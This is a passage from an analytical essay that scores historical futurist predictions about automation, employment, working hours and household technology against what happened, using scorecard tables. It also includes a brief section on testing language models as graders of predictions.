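A prediction that came true late doesn't show that he could tell when it would happen. A company that had started selling translating telephones in 2003 on his advice would probably have gone bankrupt. If lateness never counts against a prediction, any claim that something possible will happen is either true or still pending, so no futurist can be wrong about it.

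*Futurism's Track Record* makes a similar distinction, based on its author's impressions from reading many old predictions rather than on a count. It says futurists were much better than educated opinion at judging what would be feasible, but were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to foresee social consequences. The three cases above fit this fairly well, although they are too few to test it.

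Predictions that came true late would have to be common to change a forecaster's score much over a long record. Clarke has 148 misses in Karnofsky's table, and 14 of them would have to become hits to raise his hit rate by five points.

### Can language models do the grading?

Disagreements like these would matter less if scoring took less work, because several people could score the same texts under different rules. In 2025 Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, tested whether language models could do much of the work in Arb's study, using a newspaper article in which Arb had found 14 predictions. OpenAI's o1 was more consistent than the first model he tried, and found between 12 and 17 predictions on each run.

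In a typical run, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions. It missed two about birth rates, perhaps because Spicer had told it to extract only claims about technology. It also missed predictions of a space station and a return to the Moon, which Spicer thought it had merged with other claims about space. Its marks agreed with Arb's on 7 of the 10. Two scorers who assigned marks at random, in the proportions of Asimov's overall record, would agree on 3 or 4, so the model did better than chance, though the sample is very small.

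But Spicer had rewritten his instructions several times to bring the model's generally harsher marks closer to Arb's. The 7 therefore partly measures how well the model imitated one set of judges. If the harsher marks were closer to Luu's standard, correcting them removed useful information.

His second test, described in *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), went worse. He graded a scenario about AI himself, then gave the same text to a smaller model, o3-mini. The model extracted 29 predictions, of which he accepted 23, including two he had missed. It also merged separate claims, added a false 2030 deadline to a statement about Taiwan, and graded an event due in 2030 as if it had already happened. On a scale from 0 to 2, its marks for correctness differed from his by 0.75 on average. His average mark was 1.43, so a grader who called every prediction right would have differed from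 him by only 0.57. He expected that web search, which the model lacked, would help a great deal.

Karpathy's program processed much more text. It collected the top 30 articles on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, for each day of December 2015, along with the comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then described what had happened since, picked the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and gave commenters letter grades. Processing the 930 threads cost about $58 and took roughly an hour. Karpathy reported no comparison with human graders.

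The grades don't measure the share of predictions that came true. The instructions asked for grades "considering what happened", but didn't require a prediction, a date or a list of the claims that failed. On the site's *Hall of Fame*, one A+ goes to a commenter for being clear-eyed about two programming languages and giving a good example of their performance, which is sound technical judgement but not a forecast. Marks out of ten have a similar problem. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, a forecaster asked three AI assistants to grade him. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to his prediction that Google would consolidate its lead in AI video, while noting that rivals had narrowed the gap.

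Models do far better when the question is precise from the start. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about real events and determined the answers several months later. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, the agents drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents discarded nearly nine in ten for being vague, trivial, repetitive or impossible to check. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro then worked out the answer to each remaining question, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert checked 100 answers and found 4 errors.

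Newer models explain some of the improvement over Spicer's trials, but much of it must come from more specific wording, and Asimov's predictions can't be made more specific now. FutureSearch also found that agents struggled to show that something had not happened, especially when the event was obscure and a search returned nothing. This is a serious weakness when scoring old futurism, because marking a prediction wrong usually means showing that the predicted thing did not happen.

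## What did futurists predict about jobs and working hours?

Predictions about work are easier to check than most old predictions, because governments have counted jobs, unemployment and working hours for decades. Since 1930, futurists have variously predicted mass unemployment, a fifteen-hour working week and no dramatic change. Most of the best-known predictions concern the United States, which has good statistics on work.

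### The automation debate of 1964 to 1966

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. It covered revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the pairing of computers with self-regulating machines, but was mostly about the last. In a passage quoted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*, the committee described "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor". It predicted that jobs would soon fail to distribute income widely enough, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

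The economist Robert Theobald (1964), another signatory, gave the reasoning in more detail in *Cybernation and Human Rights*. He argued that a few people at computers could run whole systems of machines, and that the newest machines could practically repair themselves. He thought this was completely new, so people could take no reassurance from the previous 150 years of mechanisation.

In August 1964, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress and asked it to look ten years ahead. The fourteen members included union leaders, Thomas Watson Jr of IBM, and Daniel Bell, the chairman of the Commission on the Year 2000. The New York Review of Books said their task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two of them were economists.

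Their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. The argument rests on simple arithmetic. If workers produce more per hour, and more people want work, the economy has to sell more each year just to keep unemployment where it is:

required output growth = productivity growth + labour-force growth − yearly fall in hours

Output grew by 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth would have prevented the rise. For the coming decade it expected productivity to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%. Hours had been falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year, so output would have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising.

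Events quickly supported the commission's diagnosis. Unemployment fell from 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, when the report came out, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss the fears of 1964* (2014). Technology had not regressed in those eighteen months, but tax cuts had raised spending, and the Vietnam War was about to raise it further.

The commission was also right to expect no sharp break in technical progress and no great acceleration in output per hour, which grew more slowly over the next decade than it had since the war. Its one mistake was to underestimate the growth of the labour force, which was about 2.6% a year in the 1970s, largely because more women took paid work. The number of Americans with jobs still rose, from about 70 million in 1964 to 99 million in 1980. Unemployment reached 8.5% in 1975, during a deep recession, after several years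 in which output had grown more slowly than the commission's formula required.

Sixty years after the committee predicted a collapse of work, more than 160 million Americans have jobs, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 who work has risen from about two-thirds to about four-fifths. The committee set no date, so its supporters could say that the collapse is still coming.

The commission summed up its view in the phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but it took the losses seriously. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46% in seven years. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time in 1964, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year. The commission therefore recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for people who could find no other work. The committee had wanted something similar, although the two groups disagreed about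 almost all of the reasoning behind it. Three union leaders on the commission signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

### Simon, Leontief and Rifkin

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", though he was calmer about jobs than most forecasters of the period. He and Allen Newell had already written programs that proved theorems in logic, and he thought the human mind also worked by manipulating symbols. By 1985 robots were welding cars, but no machine could clean a hotel room or hold an ordinary conversation.

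Simon did not expect this to cause mass unemployment. He argued from comparative advantage that even if machines can do everything, they cost money to build and run, so firms will use them where their advantage over people is greatest and hire people for the rest. He expected more people to work in jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. In a letter published in 1966 he wrote that the world faced "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". American employment rose by about half between 1965 and 1985. The economic forecast came true, but this was an easier test than he had intended because the machines he had in mind were never built.

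The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin made a more formal forecast in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986). They fixed a list of goods for the economy to produce and calculated how many workers it would need at different speeds of automation. With rapid automation, producing the same goods in 2000 would take 20 million (11.7%) fewer workers than with 1980 technology.

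This was easy to misread as a prediction that 20 million people would lose their jobs. If 20 million is 11.7% of the total, the economy would have needed about 170 million workers with frozen technology and about 150 million with automation. Only about 100 million Americans had jobs in 1980, so even the rapid scenario implied a large increase in employment. The comparison can't be checked, because nobody can observe an economy that stopped innovating in 1980. Armstrong and colleagues separate conditional claims like this from dated ones, and a scorer should too.

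Leontief and Duchin also expected clerical workers to fall from 17.8% of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000, and professionals to rise from 15.6% to about 20%. In 2000, clerical and administrative staff made up about 14% and professionals and technicians about 19%, although the official categories differ somewhat from those in the forecast. Leontief and Duchin were right about the direction of both changes but overestimated the fall in the clerical share.

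*The End of Work* (1995), by the American writer and activist Jeremy Rifkin, was closer in outlook to the 1964 memorandum. Rifkin predicted that software would bring civilisation nearer to a "near-workerless world", and counted more than 90 million of the 124 million American jobs as potentially vulnerable. Workers who left farms had moved to factories, and workers who left factories had moved to services. Rifkin argued that computers were now entering every sector at once, so displaced workers would have nowhere to go except a small class of highly skilled jobs. Like the 1964 committee, he gave no firm date, but employment moved in the opposite direction over the next five years, as the American economy added about 12 million jobs and unemployment fell to 4%.

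### The 47% and the radiologists

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, with its famous estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers. They worked in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations.
2. They described every occupation by nine features that make work hard to automate, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity.
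3. A statistical program learned how the features related to the 70 judgements and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They added up the workers in occupations with a probability above 70%, who made up 47% of the total.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of employment in occupations they considered potentially automatable in "perhaps a decade or two". It is neither the chance that a given worker will lose a job nor the share of jobs that will disappear. They wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace, which would also depend on wages, regulation and the cost of machines.

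Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated almost equally risky have since gone in different directions. They gave telemarketers a 99% probability of being automatable, and the number of telemarketers in government surveys fell by more than half between 2013 and 2023. Cashiers, at 97%, stayed at about 3.3 million. Accountants and auditors, at 94%, grew from about 1.2 million to 1.4 million. Frey and Osborne were estimating whether jobs could be automated, so these figures don't refute them, but they do show that the ratings were a poor guide to employment ten years later.

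Other economists thought the method exaggerated even the potential for automation. In a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers did in their jobs. People with the same job title did quite different things, and most did some work that was hard to automate. The economists estimated that 9% of jobs in the United States could be automated.

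Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a much more specific prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was obvious that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, because a program could learn from far more scans than any doctor would see in a lifetime.

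The ten years ended in November 2026. Many programs now match radiologists on particular kinds of scan, so Hinton was partly right about the task. But his advice was wrong, because a hospital that had followed it in 2016 would have been short of radiologists by the early 2020s. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology, that vacancies were at a high, and that average pay had risen to $520,000. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

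### Working hours

John Maynard Keynes made the most famous prediction about working hours in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher by 2030, provided there were no major wars and no great growth in population. People's basic needs would be easy to meet. Most would still want to do some work, and he suggested "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" to share the remaining work.

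Keynes was right about income, even though his two conditions were not met. Income per person is now about six times its 1930 level in the United States and between four and five times in Britain. But American workers work about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week averaged over the whole year. Germans work the fewest hours in the OECD, about 1,340 a year, and still average 26 a week. People took part of the extra leisure as retirement instead. More than half of American men over 65 were working in 1930, compared with about a quarter now.

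In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Wiener described a leisure-oriented society with a working year of 1,100 hours by the end of the century. People would work four days of seven and a half hours each week and take thirteen weeks of holiday. Many readers took this scenario as a forecast, but the actual working year turned out to be about 700 hours longer.

Simply extrapolating the past decline in working hours would have been far more accurate. According to the commission's table, average hours per American worker fell from 2,662 in 1909 to 2,490 in 1929 and 1,999 in 1964. The decline was slow over the long run but uneven, with a sharp drop in the 1930s and a rise during the Second World War. The next table extends the rate of decline before each prediction and compares the result with what happened.

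| Prediction | Predicted hours a year | Extrapolated trend | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, for 2030 | 780 | About 1,780 | About 1,800 in 2024 |
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | 1,100 | 1,730 to 1,790 | About 1,830 |

The actual figures come from the OECD and cover slightly different workers, and Keynes did not have the early American data, which a later economist estimated. Neither problem could explain a gap of several hundred hours. The commission itself expected "a continued slow and irregular decline", and hours fell slowly until about 1980. They have hardly changed since, so even the trend line slightly overestimated leisure.

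Keynes and Kahn both assumed that people would take a large part of their growing wealth as free time. American output per hour roughly doubled between 1964 and 2000, so a worker in 2000 could produce in 1,100 hours what had taken about 2,200 hours in 1964, slightly more than the average worker put in that year. People could therefore have worked the shorter year if they had accepted an income not much above that of 1964, but few were content with that, and few employers offered the choice.

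In his 1964 essay, Asimov predicted that by 2014 machines would do nearly all routine jobs better than people. Most remaining workers would tend machines, boredom would be widespread, and psychiatry would be the most important branch of medicine. In a society of enforced leisure, he wrote, "the most glorious single word in the vocabulary will have become *work*!" In 2014, about 6% of American workers were unemployed, mostly because of the financial crisis, and those with jobs worked about as many hours as workers did in 1980. Asimov predicted communications well because he described what engineers would build, but to predict work he had to foresee how employers and workers would use the technology.

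### The scorecard

The table applies the verdicts used for other predictions to the twelve best-known claims about jobs and hours.

| Prediction | Reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930: a fifteen-hour week by 2030 | Growing wealth would satisfy basic needs | About 35 hours in the United States, 26 in Germany | Almost certain miss |
| Triple Revolution committee, 1964: production needs ever less human labour | Computers and automatic machines break with the past | Employment more than doubled | Miss, though undated |
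| Asimov, 1964: enforced leisure by 2014 | Machines do routine jobs better | Hours about the same as in 1980 | Miss |
| Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Programs already solved logical problems | Most jobs were still beyond machines | Miss |
| Simon, 1965: no mass unemployment from automation | Comparative advantage | Employment up by half by 1985 | Hit |
| Commission, 1966: no sharp break in technical progress within ten years | Steady productivity growth, slow spread of inventions | Growth in output per hour slowed | Hit |
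| Commission, 1966: hours fall slowly and irregularly | Trend since 1909 | Slow fall until about 1980 | Hit |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: a 1,100-hour year by 2000 | Rich societies choose leisure | About 1,830 hours | Miss, if read as a forecast |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1986: 20 million fewer workers needed in 2000 than with old technology | Same goods, less labour | Nobody can observe the comparison | Cannot be judged |
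| Rifkin, 1995: a near-workerless world | Computers enter every sector at once | Employment grew by over 35 million | Miss so far, undated |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of jobs at high risk | Expert judgement extended by a statistical model | Risky occupations shrank, held steady or grew | Cannot be judged |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning beats radiologists in five or ten years, so stop training them | Programs learn from more scans | Good programs, record training places | Near miss on the task, miss on the advice |

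Only three of the twelve predictions are hits. This share doesn't show how accurate futurists in general were about work, because these predictions are famous, and alarming predictions become famous more easily. In all three hits, the futurists looked only ten to twenty years ahead and expected an existing pattern to continue. Several of the misses were about a much more distant future, which made them harder to get right.

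### The jobs in *July 20, 2019*

Arb's file on the 1986 book published under Clarke's name provides a less famous group of predictions. It contains seventeen claims that machines would take over or assist with some kind of paid work, that new fields would create jobs, or that leisure would grow. These are all of them, apart from claims about household robots:

| Claim about 2019 | Arb's verdict |
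|---|---|
| Factories have no people on the production line | Right |
| Computers eliminate some clerical and maintenance jobs | Right |
| Computers advise doctors and do not replace them | Right |
| Technology gives people more leisure | Right |
| Robots work as crime fighters, builders, nuclear inspectors and undersea explorers (four claims) | All right |
| Robots do dangerous or dull work such as defusing bombs | Right |
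| Hospitals rely on robots, from emptying bedpans to brain surgery | Ambiguous |
| Thousands of programmers have to retrain | Wrong |
| AI systems staff an office with no people in it | Wrong |
| Computers work as psychotherapists | Wrong |
| Robots star in films | Wrong |
| Robots work as companions | Wrong |
| Seabed mining and large-scale fish farming become new fields (two claims) | Both wrong |

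That makes nine right, seven wrong and one ambiguous, a hit rate of 56% without the ambiguous claim and 53% with it. Both are better than Clarke's overall rate of 47%, but the verdicts on robots are lenient. Arb's evidence for robot crime fighters includes a police robot that killed a suspect with explosives in Dallas in 2016, and its evidence for robot builders is a Japanese test of automated dam construction. Machines could do some of the work in both cases, but police forces and building firms still employ millions of people.

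Two other predictions rated correct would be wrong on a strict reading. The book had said that humans would rarely be in sight, but American manufacturers employed almost 13 million people in 2019, many of them on production lines. Hours per worker had barely changed since 1986, which poorly supports the claim about leisure. Marking both wrong would lower the share of correct predictions to 7 of 16, or 44%. The rater agreed that computers had eliminated some clerical jobs, but added that there was no net unemployment.

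### From a task to a job to total employment

Most of the failed predictions of mass unemployment were based on the reasoning that if a machine can do a task, the job will disappear, and if enough jobs disappear, total employment will fall. In practice, each step of this reasoning failed.

**The machine must be able to do the task.** Sometimes it couldn't, as with the machines Simon predicted for 1985. Other machines worked only in a laboratory or were too expensive. Studies for the commission found that the average major invention took about 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and that another 1 to 15 years passed before half the firms in an industry had adopted it. A futurist who sees a working prototype and predicts unemployment within five years will usually be too early, even if the technology eventually succeeds.

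A prediction that a job will disappear can be wrong because most jobs consist of many tasks. If a program reads the scans, a radiologist still has to talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and supervise procedures. Even if a machine does most of the work in an occupation, the number of workers can still rise, because the product becomes cheaper and people buy more of it.

Suppose a town has 100 weavers who each make 10 metres of cloth a day. Cloth sells for £1 a metre, and for simplicity the weavers receive the whole price, so each earns £10 a day. A new loom then doubles each weaver's output, and competition halves the price. The effect on the weavers depends on how much more cloth people buy.

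| | Before the loom | Sales rise by half | Sales triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres per weaver per day | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Price per metre | £1.00 | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| Metres sold per day | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Weavers needed | 100 | 75 | 150 |
| Spending on cloth per day | £1,000 | £750 | £1,500 |

The same machine can destroy jobs or create them, depending on how much more people buy when the price falls. If a machine halves both the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth and its price, sales have to double to keep every weaver in work. The economist James Bessen has shown that machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, yet the number of factory weavers grew. People had owned few clothes and bought many more when clothes became cheap. By the twentieth century most had enough, and jobs in weaving declined.

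Farming had reached that second stage by the time the commission studied it. Output per hour on American farms rose by 5.7% a year after the war, but total farm output grew by only 1.4% a year because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Demand for radiology has so far been more like the early demand for cloth. Mousa reports that when American hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made each scan faster to read, doctors ordered many more scans.

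Leontief and Duchin deliberately left out this effect by holding the list of goods fixed. Frey and Osborne did not address it, because they asked only what computers could do. Readers who used either study to forecast job losses had to make their own assumption about the effect, and they usually assumed that sales would stay the same.

Total employment need not fall when the 25 weavers lose their jobs. Cloth buyers now spend £750 a day on cloth instead of £1,000. If they spend the other £250 on meals, haircuts and furniture, that money pays 25 people £10 a day to provide them. Something similar happened across the American economy between 1947 and 1965, when output per hour in private business rose by about 80% and total employment rose by 22%.

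The example leaves out much of what makes the process painful or slow. A weaver of 55 may never become a cook, and the new jobs may be in another city. If loom owners neither spend nor invest the £250 they keep as profit, demand and employment fall, which is why the commission insisted that governments had to keep demand growing.

The example also assumes that people will do the new work. If machines could cook the meals and cut the hair more cheaply, the £250 would go to the machines' owners. Armstrong and colleagues list a conditional prediction that the economist Robin Hanson made in 1994. He predicted that an AI as capable as a person would put ordinary people out of work on a large scale if its owners could copy it easily and run it cheaply. Simon's reply would be that people keep a comparative advantage in something. Even if they do, that work may not pay enough to live on. Past failures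 of job-loss predictions can't settle this disagreement, because every machine so far has left a great many tasks that only people could do. The record is a good reason to distrust Rifkin's timing, but it is weaker evidence against Hanson's claim, because his condition has never been met.

### The evidence in late 2026

The strongest recent evidence of a change concerns office work and young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from a large American payroll company. It found that from late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained. The paper compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the result. A study by the Budget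 Lab at Yale, published a few weeks later, found that the mix of occupations across the whole economy was not changing much faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet.

By November 2026 the weakness in office jobs was visible in national totals. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to the Axios summary *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Companies had stopped hiring rather than laid off large numbers of people, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

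It is hard to blame AI for the whole decline, which began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms had put such tools to serious use. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may have prolonged a decline that began for other reasons. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar hiring would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace.

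Total employment has not fallen. The two changes add up to a gain of about 3.7 million jobs since April 2023, so the evidence concerns which jobs exist and who gets them. It is too early to tell whether lower costs will raise demand for office work, as they did for cloth, or whether office jobs will decline, as farm jobs did.

The commission had suggested watching output per hour, since a technological change large enough to transform the economy would probably show up there. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had risen by 2.1% in a year. That is slower than the 2.5% a year the commission recorded for the same sector after the war, when employers kept adding jobs. Firms may need years to reorganise around a new tool before the gains appear in national figures, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't rule out much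 faster growth later. The 2026 figure does suggest that machines had not yet replaced office workers on anything like the scale Rifkin expected in 1995.

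## What did they predict about life at home?

Futurists who expected machines to shorten the working week usually expected them to do the housework too. People looking back at these predictions tend to pick the ones that suit them. Ford's *House of Tomorrow*, an account of a show house that its subsidiary Philco-Ford built in the 1960s, describes the predictions as having "mostly come true" and mentions microwaved meals and online shopping. O'Reilly's *The Perils of Prediction* introduces a 1950 article about the home of 2000 by mentioning food made from sawdust, family helicopters and plates that dissolve. Grading every household prediction in a source avoids this problem.

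In *Miracles You'll See In The Next Fifty Years* (1950), Waldemar Kaempffert, the science editor of the New York Times, described the Dobsons, an invented suburban family. He thought he would stay close to reality if he kept to inventions that were already in the laboratory. Asimov's 1964 essay on 2014 also has a good deal about the home. The short film *1999 A.D.* (1967) follows an astrophysicist named Michael, his wife Karen and their eight-year-old son James through a day in a house run by a central computer. Philco-Ford sponsored the film, according to the National Film Preservation Foundation's *33 More Films Added to NFPF's Online Field Guide to Sponsored Films* (2017).

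### Fifty-three predictions

The tables cover the house, its equipment and what people do there. They leave out transport, paid work, farming and medicine outside the home. If the author gave no quantity, a prediction counts as a hit if at least a quarter of American households had the thing by the stated year, and as late if they reached that level afterwards. If the author claimed only that something would exist, its existence is enough for a hit.

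| Theme | Kaempffert, for 2000 | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Metal, plastic and clay replace wood, brick and stone | Miss | Builders framed about nine in ten new houses in wood |
| House | A furnished eight-room house costs $5,000 | Miss | That is about $36,000 in 2000 money; the median new house cost $169,000 |
| House | Houses last about 25 years | Miss | Half of American homes were already about 30 years old |
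| House | Air conditioning | Hit | About three-quarters of homes had it |
| House | Sunshine heats many farmhouses | Miss | It heated far less than 1% of homes |
| House | Electricity warms the walls and cooks the food | Near miss | Over half of homes cooked with it, but few heated walls |
| House | Blankets of glass aerogel | Miss | Aerogel remained a specialist insulator |
| Chores | A chemical replaces razor and soap | Miss | Most men still shaved |
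| Chores | Plates dissolve, so nobody needs a dishwasher | Miss | About half of homes had a dishwasher |
| Chores | People hose down the furniture | Miss | Living rooms had no drains |
| Chores | Paper tablecloths and napkins | Near miss | Only the napkins became usual |
| Chores | Every home has an electronic stove for frozen food | Hit | Over four in five had a microwave oven |
| Chores | Only a few die-hards cook | Miss | Most households cooked regularly |
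| Chores | Milk and soup arrive as frozen bricks | Miss | Shops sold milk chilled and most soup in tins |
| Calls | Friends see each other on the telephone | Late | Video calls became common after 2010 |
| Shopping | Much shopping happens by television | Late | Online sales were about 1% of retail sales, and about 16% by 2024 |

| Theme | Asimov, for 2014 | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
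| House | Walls and ceilings glow in changing colours | Miss | Some lamps changed colour, but walls did not glow |
| House | Windows are unnecessary, or darken themselves | Miss | Nearly every house had ordinary windows |
| House | Underground houses are fairly common | Miss | They were curiosities |
| House | Underwater houses attract water-sports enthusiasts | Miss | Only a few researchers stayed on the seabed, for days at a time |
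| House | Appliances run on radioactive batteries | Miss | They used mains power or lithium batteries |
| Chores | A kitchen unit makes the breakfast ordered overnight | Near miss | Coffee makers had timers, but people cooked the eggs |
| Chores | Semi-prepared meals wait in the freezer | Hit | Supermarkets sold aisles of them |
| Chores | A small corner remains for cooking by hand | Near miss | Hand cooking survived, but took up the whole kitchen |
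| Robots | Robots exist but are neither common nor very good | Hit | Over ten million were cleaning floors, and doing little else |
| Robots | IBM may exhibit a clumsy robot housemaid | Near miss | Laboratory robots did single chores, slowly |
| Robots | Gardening robots have appeared | Hit | Robot lawnmowers had been on sale since the 1990s |
| Calls | People see whoever they telephone | Hit | Skype and FaceTime were ordinary |
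| Calls | The same screen shows documents and books | Hit | Phones and tablets did this |
| Leisure | Wall screens replace the television set | Hit | Flat panels had replaced the bulky tube |
| Leisure | Transparent cubes for 3D television appear | Near miss | Small experimental 3D displays existed, but not for television |

| Theme | Philco-Ford, for 1999 | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
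| House | Hexagonal modules that a family adds as it grows | Miss | Almost nobody lived in them |
| House | A fuel cell supplies power and water and burns waste | Miss | Utilities did this |
| House | Windows tint themselves | Miss | Self-tinting glass was common only in spectacles |
| Chores | The freezer passes portions to the microwave | Near miss | People moved the food themselves |
| Chores | Disposable dishes at ordinary meals | Miss | Most families washed plates |
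| Chores | Wardrobes clean the clothes | Miss | Steam cabinets came later and stayed rare |
| Chores | The sink dispenses water, soap and hot air | Miss | Public washrooms had these, not homes |
| Computer | A home computer keeps records, teaches and plays | Hit | Nearly half of households had a computer |
| Computer | All the family's papers are in its memory | Near miss | Some files were, but most papers were in drawers |
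| Computer | It plans menus from health records | Miss | People chose their own meals |
| Computer | It shows weather forecasts on demand | Hit | Websites did this |
| Computer | A couch checks the body and informs the doctor | Miss | Homes had scales and thermometers |
| Shopping | Karen orders goods by push-button | Late | Online sales were under 1% of retail sales |
| Shopping | Michael pays bills and checks balances on screen | Late | Few households banked online |
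| Calls | Instant written messages to anywhere | Hit | About a third of households were online |
| Calls | Michael talks to a friend by video | Late | Video calls became common after 2010 |
| Calls | Screens connect the rooms of the house | Miss | Few homes had them |
| Leisure | James attends school two mornings a week | Miss | Fewer than 2% of children learned mainly at home |
| Leisure | He plays chess against a computer | Hit | Any home computer could play |
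| Leisure | Guests watch and copy 3D recordings | Near miss | Families copied tapes, but not in 3D |
| Leisure | A machine imitates all instruments and helps compose | Hit | Home computers and keyboards did this |
| Leisure | Party guests play separate simulated games | Cannot be judged | The film does not explain the games |

The totals by theme are:

| Theme | Items | Hit | Late | Near miss | Miss | Cannot be judged |
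|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, materials and energy | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Cooking, cleaning and washing | 14 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Robots | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *All physical* | 32 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| Shopping and banking | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls and messages | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning and entertainment | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Home computer, records and health | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
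| *All information* | 21 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The futurists were fully right on 8 of 20 judged predictions about information services (40%) and 5 of 32 physical predictions (16%). A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten. If predictions that came true late also count as right, the share for information services rises to 65%, but the share for physical predictions stays at 16% because none of those did.

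Asimov did best, with 6 hits out of 15 (40%), close to his 35% across all subjects under the same scoring rule. Philco-Ford got 5 of 21 and Kaempffert 2 of 16. Asimov got two hits on robots partly because he predicted only that they would exist and wouldn't be very good.

Quartz's *Virtual reality, home shopping, screens* rates the film's predictions from one to five rockets. Eight information services, from shopping to games, average 4.25 rockets, and five physical items, including the kitchen and the wardrobe, average 2.2. The review compares the film with 2017 rather than 1999, which helps predictions that came true late. Open Culture's *Watch a Short 1967 Film That Imagines How We’d Live in 1999* (2019) quotes a similarly favourable judgement from the fact-checking site Snopes, that online shopping and bill payment became commonplace within a few years of 1999. Those predictions still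 came true late.

Part of the gap comes from how the futurists worded their claims. They described information services by function and physical things by material or appearance. Philco-Ford put shopping, banking and letters on separate machines, and Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2014) counted three single-purpose monitors in Michael's office. Michael writes his letters with a stylus on a screen. A grader who required the stylus would count email as a near miss, and one who required a dedicated composing machine would count the music prediction as a near miss. With both changes, the information rate would fall to 30%, still nearly twice the physical rate.

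Physical inventions also had to beat something that already worked. Kaempffert wanted to dissolve dirty plates in very hot water, and Philco-Ford wanted to throw them away. The newsreader Walter Cronkite toured a mock-up of Philco-Ford's house on CBS in 1967 and described a kitchen that melted the plates and moulded new ones for the next meal. Smithsonian Magazine's *3D-TV, Automated Cooking and Robot Housemaids* remarks that nobody explained why this would be easier than washing them. Dishwashers were already on sale, and families bought those instead. Houses also change slowly because most people live in one built decades earlier, whereas a new online service needs no building work.

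### The video telephone

All three sources include a telephone with a picture, which engineers had demonstrated long before. *Video Chat Is Helping Us Stay Connected in Lockdown* (Uenuma, 2020) describes how, in April 1927, AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, let reporters in New York watch Herbert Hoover speak from Washington. The picture travelled only one way, and the Boston Globe saw "no definite purpose" in it.

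AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair and opened public booths in three cities. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. In 1970 the company began renting sets to offices in Pittsburgh for $160 a month, or about $1,000 in 2014 money according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* (2014). The picture was black and white and about five inches across.

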